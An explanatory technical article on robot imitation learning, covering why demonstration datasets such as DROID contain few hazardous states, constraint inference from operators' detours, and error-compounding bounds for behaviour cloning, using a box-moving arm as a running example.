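# Why robots trained on safe demonstrations lack experience of hazardous states

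## How does a robot learn from demonstrations, and what counts as a hazardous state?

In imitation learning, a robot learns a task from recorded examples. A person performs the task, usually by steering the robot from a distance, while a computer records the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the person's commands. Engineers then train a neural network on the recordings to output similar commands in similar situations. Many robot arms learn this way, as do some mobile robots and self-driving cars. The recordings mostly show people completing the task cleanly. They seldom include near-collisions, dropped loads or people stepping into the workspace, although a robot may encounter all of these once it works on its own.

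*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, compares learning from demonstrations with two other approaches. A programmer can specify by hand what the robot should do in every situation, but this soon becomes unmanageable. Or the programmer can write a reward, a formula that scores outcomes, and let the robot find high-scoring behaviour by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Good rewards are hard to write, a robot may score well without doing what its designers wanted, and trial and error on a real machine can be expensive or unsafe. It is often easier and safer for an expert to show the robot the task. But because this method avoids dangerous trials, it also produces very few records of them.

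### From recordings to a policy

A robot arm might learn to move boxes from a conveyor to a shelf while a person works nearby, labeling the boxes and occasionally reaching over to straighten one on the shelf. To demonstrate the task, an operator drives the arm with a joystick or similar device, which roboticists call teleoperation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the recorded data as a sequence of pairs, each holding the state at one time step and the action the operator chose there. If the operator moves 200 boxes and each move takes 500 time steps, the dataset holds 100,000 pairs. A recording in which the operator finishes the job without failure or danger is called a nominal demonstration.

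The state is the whole situation, including where the arm, the box and the worker are and how fast each is moving. No robot has access to all of that, only to an observation, which is whatever its cameras and joint sensors deliver at that moment. The policy is the learned function that turns the observation into the next action or actions. Textbook formulas usually assume that the observation and the state are the same. Santana points out that the algorithms still run when they differ, though the missing information may hurt performance.

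The simplest way to train a policy from these pairs is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning: given a recorded state, predict the operator's action. The objective is to find the network settings for which the policy's actions differ least from the operator's, on average over all the recorded pairs. In symbols:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j,\ \pi_\theta(s_j)\big)$$

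Here $M$ is the number of recorded pairs, $s_j$ and $a_j$ are the state and the operator's action in pair $j$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with network settings $\theta$. The loss $\ell$ grows as the policy's action moves further from the operator's. For continuous commands, such as gripper velocity, a common choice is the squared distance between the two actions. When the robot picks from a fixed list of actions, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigned to the operator's choice.

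Because the objective is an average, rare moments barely affect it. Suppose the box is slipping from the gripper in 20 of the 100,000 pairs. A policy that matches the operator everywhere else and has a loss of 1 on each of those 20 has an average loss of 0.0002. An engineer who looked only at this average would think training had gone very well.

### The states a robot meets on its own

The operator's driving produced every state in that average. In a rollout, which is one run of the policy on the robot or in simulation, the policy's own actions determine which states come next. If the gripper arrives two centimetres too far to the left, the next camera image may show a scene that the operator never produced, and the policy must act from there. Such errors can grow over a run.

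*Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) distinguishes two distributions, $d_E$ for the observations in the demonstrations and $d_{\pi_\theta}$ for the observations that arise when the learned policy runs. Covariate shift is the mismatch between the two.

Santana lists several reasons for the mismatch. The network may be too small to reproduce everything the operator did, and a finite set of recordings will miss some variations of the task. Sensors add noise and commands arrive late. Human operators also overshoot and hesitate, so a faithful copy of their commands can still perform worse than they intended. New camera images help a robot correct deviations as it goes, but according to *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), this feedback does not ensure that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation. Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A Survey of Imitation Learning*,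 before large robot models became common, that a cloned policy that drifts off the demonstrated states has not learned how to get back to them. They considered this particularly dangerous in driving, where recovering from a mistake can prevent an accident.

So a low average loss on the operator's states is weak evidence about how a rollout will go. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, cite the robomimic study, which trained policies with six algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks. It found that a low loss on held-back demonstrations did not guarantee success at the task. The study did not measure harm, but the loss is probably no better a guide to dangerous moments, which are rarer in the recordings than ordinary ones.

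The usual account of covariate shift attributes it to copying errors and leaves out changes in the workspace. If a policy copied the operator perfectly in the same workspace, $d_{\pi_\theta}$ and $d_E$ would coincide and the shift would vanish. But suppose the operator recorded all 200 box moves on a quiet morning, with nobody else around. Even a perfect copy will meet the worker on its first afternoon, in states that the demonstrations don't contain.

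### Vision-language-action models

Many of the largest robot policies today are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction, such as "put the small boxes on the top shelf", and outputs robot motions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace VLAs to RT-2, a model from 2023. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, largely from the web, and train it further on robot demonstrations. Most recent VLAs for robot arms output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, rather than a single action.

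Developers use demonstrations at two stages. They first pretrain a model on a very large mixture of tasks and often of robots. The company Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of robot data for its π0 model in 2024, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes training on more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories. Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations from the particular robot and task, and Kadam and Parsa call supervised fine-tuning the default. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a contest entry, reports that π0.5 is still a widely used starting point more than a year after its release. For the box-moving arm, an engineer would probably download a model of this kind and fine-tune it on the 200 recorded moves.

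Many VLAs use flow matching rather than a simple squared-distance loss. The network learns to turn random noise, step by step, into a chunk of actions that resembles what the operator did. This lets the policy represent several valid actions, such as gripping a cup by its handle or its rim, where a squared-distance loss would average them into a bad grip. Flow matching does not change which states the training covers. Gao and colleagues point out that all variants of behaviour cloning cover the demonstrated states and leave out the unseen ones that a policy's own errors produce.

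Some recent models learn from more than clean demonstrations. Physical Intelligence trained one successor of π0.5 on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions, and another partly on failed episodes, with each episode labeled by how good it was. These are exceptions so far. Of the 22 models that Kadam and Parsa compare, seven involve a distinctive design choice of any kind after pretraining.

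Most VLAs also receive input from only the current time step. A single image shows where the worker beside the shelf is standing but gives little indication of whether they are about to walk into the arm's path.

### What makes a state hazardous

A hazardous state is a situation in which an ordinary next action could cause harm. For example, lowering a box onto a shelf is correct in nearly every cycle, but it injures a worker whose hand is on the shelf.

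*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) defines physical safety more formally, as avoiding an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its environment, with examples that include collisions and dropped objects. Hazardous states here also include the moments just before harm occurs. The robot-safety benchmark in *LEASH* (2026) likewise counts potential as well as actual harm, such as when a robot carries a knife over a person's hand. Context also matters, since carrying a box of glass above a worker's head is more dangerous than carrying a box of towels there, though the two may look the same to the joint sensors.

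The hazards around the box-moving arm differ in their cause and in whether the robot can still recover. The cause may be the policy's own error or an outside event.

| Situation | Cause | Can the robot still recover? |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper drifts to within a few centimetres of the shelf's upright | Policy's own error | Usually: it can back off and approach again |
| The gripper closes off-centre and the box falls | Policy's own error | Often not: the box may break or hit someone |
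| The worker knocks a box askew on the conveyor | Outside event | Usually: the arm can grasp the box at its new angle |
| The worker reaches under a box that the arm is lowering | Outside event | Only if the arm stops almost at once |

Work on failure detection makes a similar distinction based on cause. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) separates process-related failures, such as a slipping grasp or a misjudged position, from external disturbances, such as an operator bumping the robot. The boundary is not sharp, because the process-related class includes variations in the object itself. A failure caused by a box's weak bottom would count as process-related even if the policy made no error. The paper also treats many external disturbances as having little industrial relevance, since a barrier around the workspace can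 prevent them. That may be fair for a fenced assembly cell, but it does not apply to an arm designed to share its space with a worker.

The recordings that could show a hazard depend on its cause. Some hazards come from the robot's own mistakes, which differ between policies, so an operator who grips boxes well will not record them by chance. Engineers can instead collect corrective data by recording expert actions in states that a learned policy reached, or in states deliberately moved off the expert's path. Other hazards come from outside events, which happen whatever the policy does. An operator could in principle record these at any time, but doing so would put someone in danger, for example by requiring them to put a hand under a moving box.

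Which moment is worth recording depends partly on whether the robot can recover. An operator can show how to back away from a near-collision, and the recording then contains a useful action for that exact state. Once the box is falling, there is usually no good action left to copy, so the useful demonstration is of a few seconds earlier, showing a better grip or a slower movement when the load starts to slip. Gao and colleagues also mention failures that leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue.

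In many of the cases involving a person, the hazard depends on whether the robot can react in time. Suppose the arm moves at 0.8 metres per second and carries out half a second of planned actions before it uses a new image. It can travel up to 40 centimetres after the worker's hand appears. An arm that moved more slowly or checked its camera more often could easily avoid the same hand at the same distance, so the entries in the last column of the table depend on the robot as well as the scene.

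### What a policy may lack

A policy can fail in a hazardous state because it lacks information about what the state looks like, which action is right there, or what harm the wrong action can cause. Gao and colleagues make the related point that recognising an object, selecting a feasible action and learning from its outcome are separate requirements.

If no recording shows a sleeve between the gripper and the shelf, the network has to produce an action for an image unlike any in its robot data, and nothing in its training determines what that action will be. Web pretraining may help, since a vision-language model has processed many pictures of arms and hands, but the evidence for this in robots is indirect. Kadam and Parsa report that when Physical Intelligence tested which data sources π0.5 needed, web data mainly helped with objects outside the robot data and had no statistically significant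 effect on overall task success. This is roughly what we would expect if web data helped the robot recognize things and did little else, but the tests involved household tasks, not hazards.

Recognising the worker would not be enough for the arm to choose the right action. If the worker appears in the 200 recordings, they are probably at the labelling table, out of the way, while the operator keeps moving boxes. A policy could learn from this to continue when a person is in view. Only a recording of an operator stopping or swinging wide for a hand on the shelf would show the right action for that state.

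The behaviour cloning objective does not account for how harmful a wrong action would be. The loss measures the distance between the policy's action and the operator's, so a command that is three centimetres off towards an empty part of the shelf adds the same amount to the average as one that is three centimetres off towards the worker's fingers. This would not matter if the policy chose the right action in every state, but real policies make errors, and nothing in training prioritises reducing the dangerous ones. In reinforcement learning, the reward scores outcomes and can penalise contact with a person far more heavily than a misplaced box. In behaviour cloning, information about harm comes only from the operator's own caution, for example in how widely the operator steers around the worker.

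## How much do demonstration datasets show, or imply, about danger?

Datasets of robot demonstrations contain few hazardous states, mostly because engineers want clean examples of a task. Behaviour cloning copies whatever it receives, so a recording of a dropped box would teach a policy to drop boxes. The recordings may still contain indirect information about danger. For example, an operator who takes a longer path around part of a table presumably had a reason to avoid it.

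### Why recordings leave danger out

Skilled operators avoid hazards before they develop. Someone who has driven the box-moving arm for a week will slow down when a box starts to slip, and will keep the gripper well clear of the shelf's upright. The control software may also prevent hazards. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) taught a two-armed robot tasks such as hanging a shirt, using software that turned the operator's hand movements into arm motion while avoiding collisions in real time. With software like this, even a clumsy command may never produce a near-collision in the data. Demonstrations for mobile robots have a similar gap. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert demonstrations rarely cover scenes close to obstacles.

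Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of robot data, report that dataset builders often discard failed and near-failure attempts or give them only a coarse label. Automatic cleaning may remove more. Ye and colleagues combined about 10,200 hours of physical and simulated recordings from six families of datasets, then excluded 135 hours (1.3%) after checking for sudden jumps in motion, extreme values and disagreement between the robot's actions and its actual movement. These checks target faulty records, but they could also remove some real collisions, because an arm that hits a shelf stops while it is still being commanded to move.

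Resetting the scene between takes also keeps hazardous states out of the data. After each take, someone returns the box to the conveyor and the arm to its starting position. Every take therefore begins in a tidy scene, and the recordings rarely show what to do about a box lying on its side behind the arm. Varying the scene does little to change this, because it alters how a take begins without adding a mishap partway through. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch et al., 2024), for example, describes collection software that periodically prompted operators to nudge the robot's base, change the lighting, or add and remove objects.

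Engineers can't stage failures that would endanger a worker, but some stage harmless ones. *EgoRecovery* (2026) describes people with head-mounted and wrist-mounted cameras who start from a staged failure and correct it by hand. Hu and colleagues doubt that this is enough even for ordinary task failures, because a staged failure may not resemble the errors that a particular policy makes. Landeg and Tambe (2026) also point out in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* that recovery data is expensive to collect and that engineers may have to pay for it again with every new robot and task.

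### What the large datasets contain

DROID is one of the best-documented demonstration datasets. Fifty people at 13 institutions recorded its 76,000 successful episodes in 564 scenes. The episodes average about 17 seconds and total about 350 hours. The data collectors marked every episode they recorded as a success or not.

About 16,000 further attempts, roughly one in six of the total, failed. Khazatsky and colleagues released these publicly but did not count them in the dataset's size or use them to train their own policies.

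Whether a demonstration is marked as a success is a poor guide to whether it was dangerous, though the failed attempts would still be a reasonable place to look for hazards. An attempt can fail without endangering anyone, as when an operator cannot get the lid onto a pot, and it can count as a success even if the operator swings a knife past someone's arm before putting it in a drawer.

People are scarce in the DROID recordings partly by design. Khazatsky and colleagues wrote their protocol to prevent common mistakes, such as a teleoperator appearing in the camera's view. The rule makes sense for learning the task, since a policy might otherwise rely on seeing a person who will not be there later. But it also removes many of the images that could teach an arm what a person beside it looks like. Bystanders may still appear in recordings from some of DROID's 52 buildings.

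In some collection methods, an operator steers the arm by a handle on its end, and Ye and colleagues note that the operator's hand may then appear in the training images. Those recordings show the arm working normally with a human hand right beside the gripper, which could teach a policy to ignore a hand there.

Other datasets offer little more. Ye and colleagues tabulate the properties of 44 real-robot datasets and list failure labels for only two, RoboMIND, with 107,000 trajectories, and its successor RoboMIND 2.0, with 310,000. The true number is somewhat higher, since the table omits DROID's success marks. Some early grasping datasets also recorded whether each grasp worked, including one of 50,000 attempts from 2015 and one of 580,000 from 2018. Scripts or learned policies drove those robots, so the data include many failures, but mostly missed or dropped grasps in controlled settings.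 The table has no column for people in the workspace or for near-collisions. Nobody appears to have published a count of hazardous states in a large robot dataset.

Hu and colleagues came closest to a count by examining a 1% subsample of DROID for two kinds of behaviour. A recovery segment returns the robot to a familiar earlier state, for example by backing the gripper away from a missed grasp. A correction segment completes the current step from where the robot is, for example by pushing a crooked lid into place. They found at least one recovery in 3.68% of episodes and at least one correction in 16.58%.

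The number of episodes sampled is not stated, but 1% of 76,000 is 760, and both percentages match whole numbers of episodes in a sample of that size. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, which assume a random sample.

| Behaviour | Share of episodes | Episodes out of 760 | 95% interval | Implied number in all of DROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one recovery | 3.68% | 28 | 2.6% to 5.3% | 1,900 to 4,000 |
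| At least one correction | 16.58% | 126 | 14.1% to 19.4% | 10,700 to 14,700 |

The recovery figure is based on about 28 episodes, so it would change noticeably if the labellers had judged a few of them differently. Hu and colleagues do not explain how they did the labelling. Their definitions cover a person taking over from a running policy, but DROID has no such policy, so someone had to decide when an operator's own second attempt counted as a recovery.

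Even an exact count of recoveries and corrections would not measure danger, because recovering from a task failure is different from recovering from a hazardous state. When the robot in Hu and colleagues' shirt task recovers, it draws the hanger back out of the collar to try again, and nobody is at risk. The count could also miss real hazards. If an operator notices a glass at the edge of the table and steers around it in one smooth movement, the episode contains neither a recovery nor a correction, though it may be one of the more useful recordings for safety. Hu and colleagues' labels make sense for their purpose, since they were interested in whether robots could finish long tasks. They went on to add recoveries and corrections deliberately and reported higher success rates.

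Counting hazards would require other labels, such as the smallest distance between the arm and a person, or the gripper's speed on contact. Someone could probably estimate a few of these from DROID's depth images, camera calibration and recordings of the arm's state. Most of the footage shows no people, which would limit what such a count could find.

### What a detour reveals

Defenders of clean demonstrations have a reply to all this. A dataset need not show a hazard to contain information about it, because careful operators act on what they want to avoid. If a cheaper path existed and the expert did not take it, the cheaper path probably breaks some constraint. Researchers call this kind of reasoning constraint inference, and Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned it into an algorithm:

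1. Write down the cost that the expert is minimising, such as the length of the path, and every constraint already known. These include the start, the goal, the way the robot moves and the limits on its motors.
2. For each demonstration, generate other paths that satisfy all the known constraints and cost less. The algorithm starts from one such path, shifts it by a random amount in a random direction while keeping it valid, and repeats.
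3. Conclude that every cheaper path must be unsafe somewhere. Otherwise the expert would have taken it.
4. Divide the space into cells and find labels, safe or unsafe, that agree with all the paths.
5. Call a cell guaranteed unsafe only if every consistent labelling marks it unsafe. To test a cell, the algorithm assumes that it is safe and checks whether any consistent labelling remains.

Step 4 is a small set of equations. Let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Then

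$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{cheaper path}} O(z) \ge 1$$

The first equation holds for every demonstration because the expert never enters an unsafe cell. The second holds for every path that scores better than the demonstration on the task objective, because any such path must enter at least one unsafe cell.

Suppose the area between the conveyor and the shelf, seen from above, is a grid with rows A to C and columns 1 to 4. The arm starts at B1 and has to reach B4. It can move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally. Shorter paths are better, and a straight move has length 1 and a diagonal one about 1.41. The operator moves the arm through A2 and A3, a path of length about 3.83.

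| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | unknown | safe | safe | unknown |
| **B** | safe (start) | one or both unsafe | one or both unsafe | safe (goal) |
| **C** | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Only the straight path through B2 and B3 has a lower cost than the operator's, at 3, so at least one of those two cells is unsafe, perhaps because the labelling table stands there. We can't infer anything about row C, because the route through C2 and C3 has the same cost as the operator's and the operator may have chosen between them at random.

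Twelve cells allow 4,096 possible unsafe regions. The demonstration shows that four cells are safe, which leaves 256. Removing the regions in which B2 and B3 are both safe leaves 192.

A second recording could help. Suppose the operator moves the arm from A2 to C2 and goes round through B1 instead of straight through B2. The straight path is again the only shorter one, and B2 is the only new cell on it, so B2 must be unsafe. That leaves 64 possible regions. We now can't tell whether B3 is unsafe, since B2 alone explains both detours.

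Chou and colleagues worked through a larger example of this kind, a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region and up to four demonstrations. They counted how many of the initial 33.5 million possible unsafe regions remained.

| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the demonstrated paths | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using the cheaper paths as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

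After four demonstrations, the paths that the expert avoided cut the possibilities from 256 to 3. More demonstrations on this grid would not narrow them further, because two cells remain in doubt and no task on the grid has a path that is more efficient than the expert's and passes through only one of them.

### What constraint inference cannot settle

Behaviour cloning does not involve this reasoning. A cloned policy may copy the operator's detour in a similar scene, but its training objective includes no comparison between the detour and the straight path. Extracting the implied information requires a separate method, which depends on assumptions that robot recordings often satisfy only loosely.

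This inference assumes a near-optimal expert. If the operator may have wandered a little, a slightly shorter path is no longer proof of danger. Chou and colleagues therefore count a path as unsafe only if it is shorter than the best safe path could possibly be. In the example above, suppose that operators take paths up to 30% longer than necessary. The best safe path could then be as short as 3.83 / 1.3, or about 2.95. The straight line has length 3, so the operator's detour might just be sloppy driving, and we learn nothing about B2 or B3.

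Real operators overshoot and hesitate, so a path with a lower cost than theirs may still be safe. Chou and colleagues tested their method on people steering around an obstacle in a driving simulator. They treated paths with less than 90% of the human's cost as certainly unsafe, and gradually lowered that probability to zero as the cost rose to match the human's. The recovered map had the highest error of any of their experiments, as they expected, because some paths would be mislabeled.

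The algorithm also assumes a known cost. The operator may have swung the arm through row A to keep the box in view of a camera, or because the joystick is easier to push that way. With path length as the assumed cost, the algorithm would wrongly infer a hazard from such a preference. Chou and colleagues fixed the cost so that a movement made to avoid something would not be confused with one made to save effort. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) relaxes this assumption by allowing the cost to be uncertain, and also addresses demonstrations that are only locally optimal.

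The algorithm also needs known dynamics to decide which better-scoring paths the robot could physically follow. Knowing the dynamics is realistic for a bare arm but much harder for a box that may slip, since slipping depends on the box's weight, its surface and the grip.

The size of the problem is another difficulty, since dividing each joint's range into ten parts gives ten million cells for a seven-joint arm. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) addresses this by describing constraints with parameters.

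Even when every assumption holds, the method leaves much of an unsafe region unidentified. Chou and colleagues proved that it can establish danger only in an outer layer of the region, no thicker than the distance the robot can travel in one time step. Any path to a deeper point must first cross this layer, and that crossing is enough to explain why the expert avoided the path. An arm that moves at up to 0.8 metres per second and records 15 steps per second travels at most about 5 centimetres per step, so the layer would be no thicker than that.

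An arm that never enters the outer layer of the unsafe region cannot reach what lies behind it, so learning only that layer would be enough to avoid the region if the layer had no gaps. Usually it does have gaps. When the cost is path length, for example, every shorter path along a long straight edge enters more than one cell of the region, and the algorithm cannot determine which of those cells makes the path unsafe. Chou and colleagues could fill such gaps by assuming that neighbouring cells tend to share a label. In one simulation with a U-shaped region, this recovered the shape without error. With this assumption, however, the algorithm no longer guarantees that the cells it marks as unsafe really are.

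All of this works best for fixed obstacles, such as the shelf's upright, that were there while the operator was driving. A worker's hand moves, but the method can in principle handle this because it can learn constraints on quantities other than position, which could include the distance between the gripper and the nearest hand. It would still need recordings in which a hand came close enough for the operator to change course.

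The operator recorded the box moves in the morning, when there was no hand to avoid, and would have driven the robot straight through the space where the worker stands in the afternoon. The first equation labels every cell on a demonstrated path as safe, so constraint inference would mark that space as safe.

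## How does a small error carry the robot into states nobody demonstrated?

The policy has no control over the worker who appears in the afternoon. But its own errors can also take the robot out of the demonstrated states, even in an unchanged workspace with nobody nearby. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about how fast the errors grow and how much extra recordings help.

### One box, step by step

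Suppose the box-moving policy outputs commands in chunks of five, so a move of 500 time steps takes 100 decisions. On the way down to a box, one chunk leaves the gripper two millimetres too far to the left. This does no harm because operators wobble by a few millimetres too, and the recordings show them steering back from similar positions.

A few decisions later the gripper is a centimetre off. Only a few of the 200 recordings pass through such a position, so the policy's correction is less reliable. None of them includes an error of two centimetres. The policy still outputs a command, which may well be to keep descending, as operators did at this height in every recording. The gripper closes on the edge of the box and lifts it at an angle. The policy now has to place a tilted box on the shelf, although none of the recordings includes one.

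Whether a run goes this way depends on what happens to an offset between one step and the next. In a simple model, the policy adds a fresh error of 0.1 millimetres at every step, and the offset already present is multiplied by a factor $g$:

$$x_{t+1} = g\,x_t + 0.1\ \text{mm}$$

The factor $g$, by which the offset is multiplied at each step, depends on the physics of the arm and on how the policy reacts to being off course. It is 0.9 if the policy removes a tenth of the offset, 1 if the policy ignores the offset, and above 1 if the policy's reaction makes the offset even slightly larger.

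| Factor $g$ | Offset after 20 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 1 | 2 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm |
| 1.05 | 3.3 mm | 21 mm | 261 mm |

The fresh error is a tenth of a millimetre in every row. All three policies could therefore have the same average loss on the operator's own states, which contain almost no offset to react to. An engineer comparing the losses could not tell that one of these arms ends up 26 centimetres off course.

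### The quadratic bound

In the classical analysis, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved an upper limit on the damage from covariate shift that grows with the square of the task's length.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. The horizon $T$ is the number of decision steps in one run. Each step costs somewhere between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run under policy $\pi$. The imitation error $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert $\pi^*$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

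$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

To see where the square comes from, consider the first mistake in a run:

1. Until the policy makes a mistake, it does exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states.
2. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability of a mistake at step $t$ in the expert's states. The probability that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is then at most $\varepsilon_t$.
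3. After a mistake the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, and the training error tells us nothing about its behaviour there. In the worst case, every step from $t$ to the end costs 1, which adds up to $T - t + 1$.
4. Summing over all the steps at which the first mistake could happen gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

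The last equality holds because the $\varepsilon_t$ average to $\varepsilon$ and so add up to $T\varepsilon$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other comes from the number of steps that mistake can ruin.

For the box-moving arm, suppose $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and every step from the first mistake onwards has a cost of 1. The chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. Adding up the chance at each of the 100 steps that a mistake has already happened gives an expected cost of about 4.9. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the expected cost would be 0.1.

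Runs get longer if the robot moves several boxes in a row and nobody tidies up in between.

| Boxes in a row | Decisions ($T$) | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected cost if every later step also fails | Expected cost if a mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 200 | 18.1% | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 500 | 39.4% | 107 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 63.2% | 368 | 1.0 |

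Going from one box to two almost quadruples the expected cost in the fourth column. The growth slows for longer runs because the cost of a 1,000-step run cannot exceed 1,000.

The bound for a single box is $T^2\varepsilon = 10$, about twice the 4.9 in the table. The table's figure is lower because its mistakes are spread evenly over the run, so a typical one ruins only about half of it. A policy that goes wrong only at the first decision, in 10% of runs, would reach the bound exactly. Its average error is still 0.001, but each mistake ruins all 100 steps. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound is tight with an example of the same form, in which the policy fails at all $T$ steps with probability $T\varepsilon$ and otherwise does as well as the expert.

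The chance that a later error cancels an earlier one doesn't help much. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a system predicts a sequence and each output depends on the one before. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

The quadratic bound is still the standard explanation for why behaviour cloning fails. A 2026 robotics lecture at the University of Washington attributes this failure to quadratic growth of error, and concludes that cloning needs a quadratic amount of data and may still perform poorly.

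### Do longer tasks need more demonstrations?

The derivation takes $\varepsilon$ as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) questioned whether it stays the same as the task gets longer. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual choice when actions come from a fixed list, and proved that the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given performance does not have to depend on the horizon.

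The argument is simplest when the operator always does the same thing in the same state. Suppose training chooses from a fixed list of $N$ candidate policies that are deterministic in the same way, and one of them matches the operator perfectly.

1. Take a candidate that would depart from the operator, at one step or more, in a share $p$ of whole runs. The chance that it nevertheless agrees with the operator throughout $n$ recorded runs is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$.
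2. The chance that any such candidate passes this test is at most $N e^{-pn}$. If we want this chance to be no more than $\delta$, we need $p = \ln(N/\delta)/n$.
3. A candidate that contradicts the operator anywhere in the recordings has given probability zero to something the operator did, and its logarithmic loss is infinite. So training discards it.
4. With probability $1-\delta$, then, the chosen policy departs from the operator in at most a share $\ln(N/\delta)/n$ of runs. If the total cost of a run can vary by at most $R$, then

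$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; R\,\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound does not depend on the horizon. With 1,000 candidates, 200 recorded box moves and $\delta = 0.05$, the share is at most about 5%, whether a move takes 100 decisions or 10,000. Foster and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers experts who act with some randomness.

This is compatible with $T^2\varepsilon$. A longer recording tests the candidates at more steps, so the average error per step can fall as the horizon rises, and the share of runs that go wrong can stay the same without more demonstrations. If every step can add a loss of 1, the range $R$ equals $T$, and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. This contradicts the lecture's claim that a quadratic amount of data is needed, at least where the theorem's assumptions hold.

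In experiments, Foster and colleagues trained policies with the logarithmic loss on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on an Atari game, varying both the horizon and the number of expert trajectories. For a given number of trajectories, the gap between the policy and the expert did not widen as the horizon grew. This is encouraging, but the demonstrations came from software experts, and a simulated walker that falls over loses only some reward.

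One assumption is that the robot uses the same policy at every step. If an engineer trained a separate network for each decision, the number of candidate policies would grow with the horizon and the dependence on $T$ would return.

The bound is also useful only if the list of candidates is short. A network with a million 32-bit settings allows about $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ candidates. With 200 recordings, the formula then gives a share far above 100%, which sets no limit. More careful ways of counting treat nearly identical networks as one candidate, but I would not assume that they make the figure useful for a large robot model. The bound is better read as an account of how cost scales than as a guarantee for a particular robot.

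For robots, the most doubtful assumption is that one candidate matches the operator perfectly. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, note that a robot often cannot reproduce the expert everywhere, because its sensors or body differ from the person's. An operator standing beside the conveyor can see the worker walk up from behind the shelf. If the robot's only camera is on its wrist and the worker is out of its view, no network can copy the operator's response, however many recordings there are. The policy must then make some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that it has to interact with the environment to learn which ones to make.

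The bound also grows with $R$, which matters a great deal for safety. If a run either succeeds or fails, $R$ is 1, and the expected extra cost in the example above is at most 0.05 failed moves per run. If the arm could also crush a worker's hand, and we count that as being as bad as 1,000 failed moves, the same 200 recordings guarantee only that the expected extra cost is below about 50 failed moves per run. Crushed hands may be very rare in practice, but the bound doesn't reflect this because it allows for every departure from the operator's actions ending in the worst outcome.

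### Continuous commands

Both analyses count a step as correct only if the policy's action matches the expert's. This makes sense for moves in a board game, but robot commands are usually continuous quantities such as velocities. If the operator commanded 0.3 metres per second and the policy outputs 0.3001, the step counts as a mistake.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) consider learning a function of one variable that never changes faster than its input, from $n$ exact samples. A learner can get within about $1/n$ of the true value on average, but in the worst case it is expected to match the true value exactly almost nowhere, so its imitation error in Ross and Bagnell's sense is 1. For $T = 100$, the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is then 10,000, although the total cost of a run cannot exceed 100.

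So for continuous commands we have to measure imitation error as a distance, as the squared loss does, and ask how a small distance affects the robot's later states. Simchowitz and colleagues studied this for a learner that receives only $n$ expert trajectories. It does not know the system's dynamics (the rule that determines the next state from the current state and command), and it cannot try out commands on the system.

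Simchowitz and colleagues first looked at systems that should be easy. A system is exponentially stable if the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step, like a well-damped door settling back after a nudge. They required the system to be exponentially stable both on its own and under the expert's control. They also required the expert to act without randomness and to be smooth, meaning that similar states lead to similar commands.

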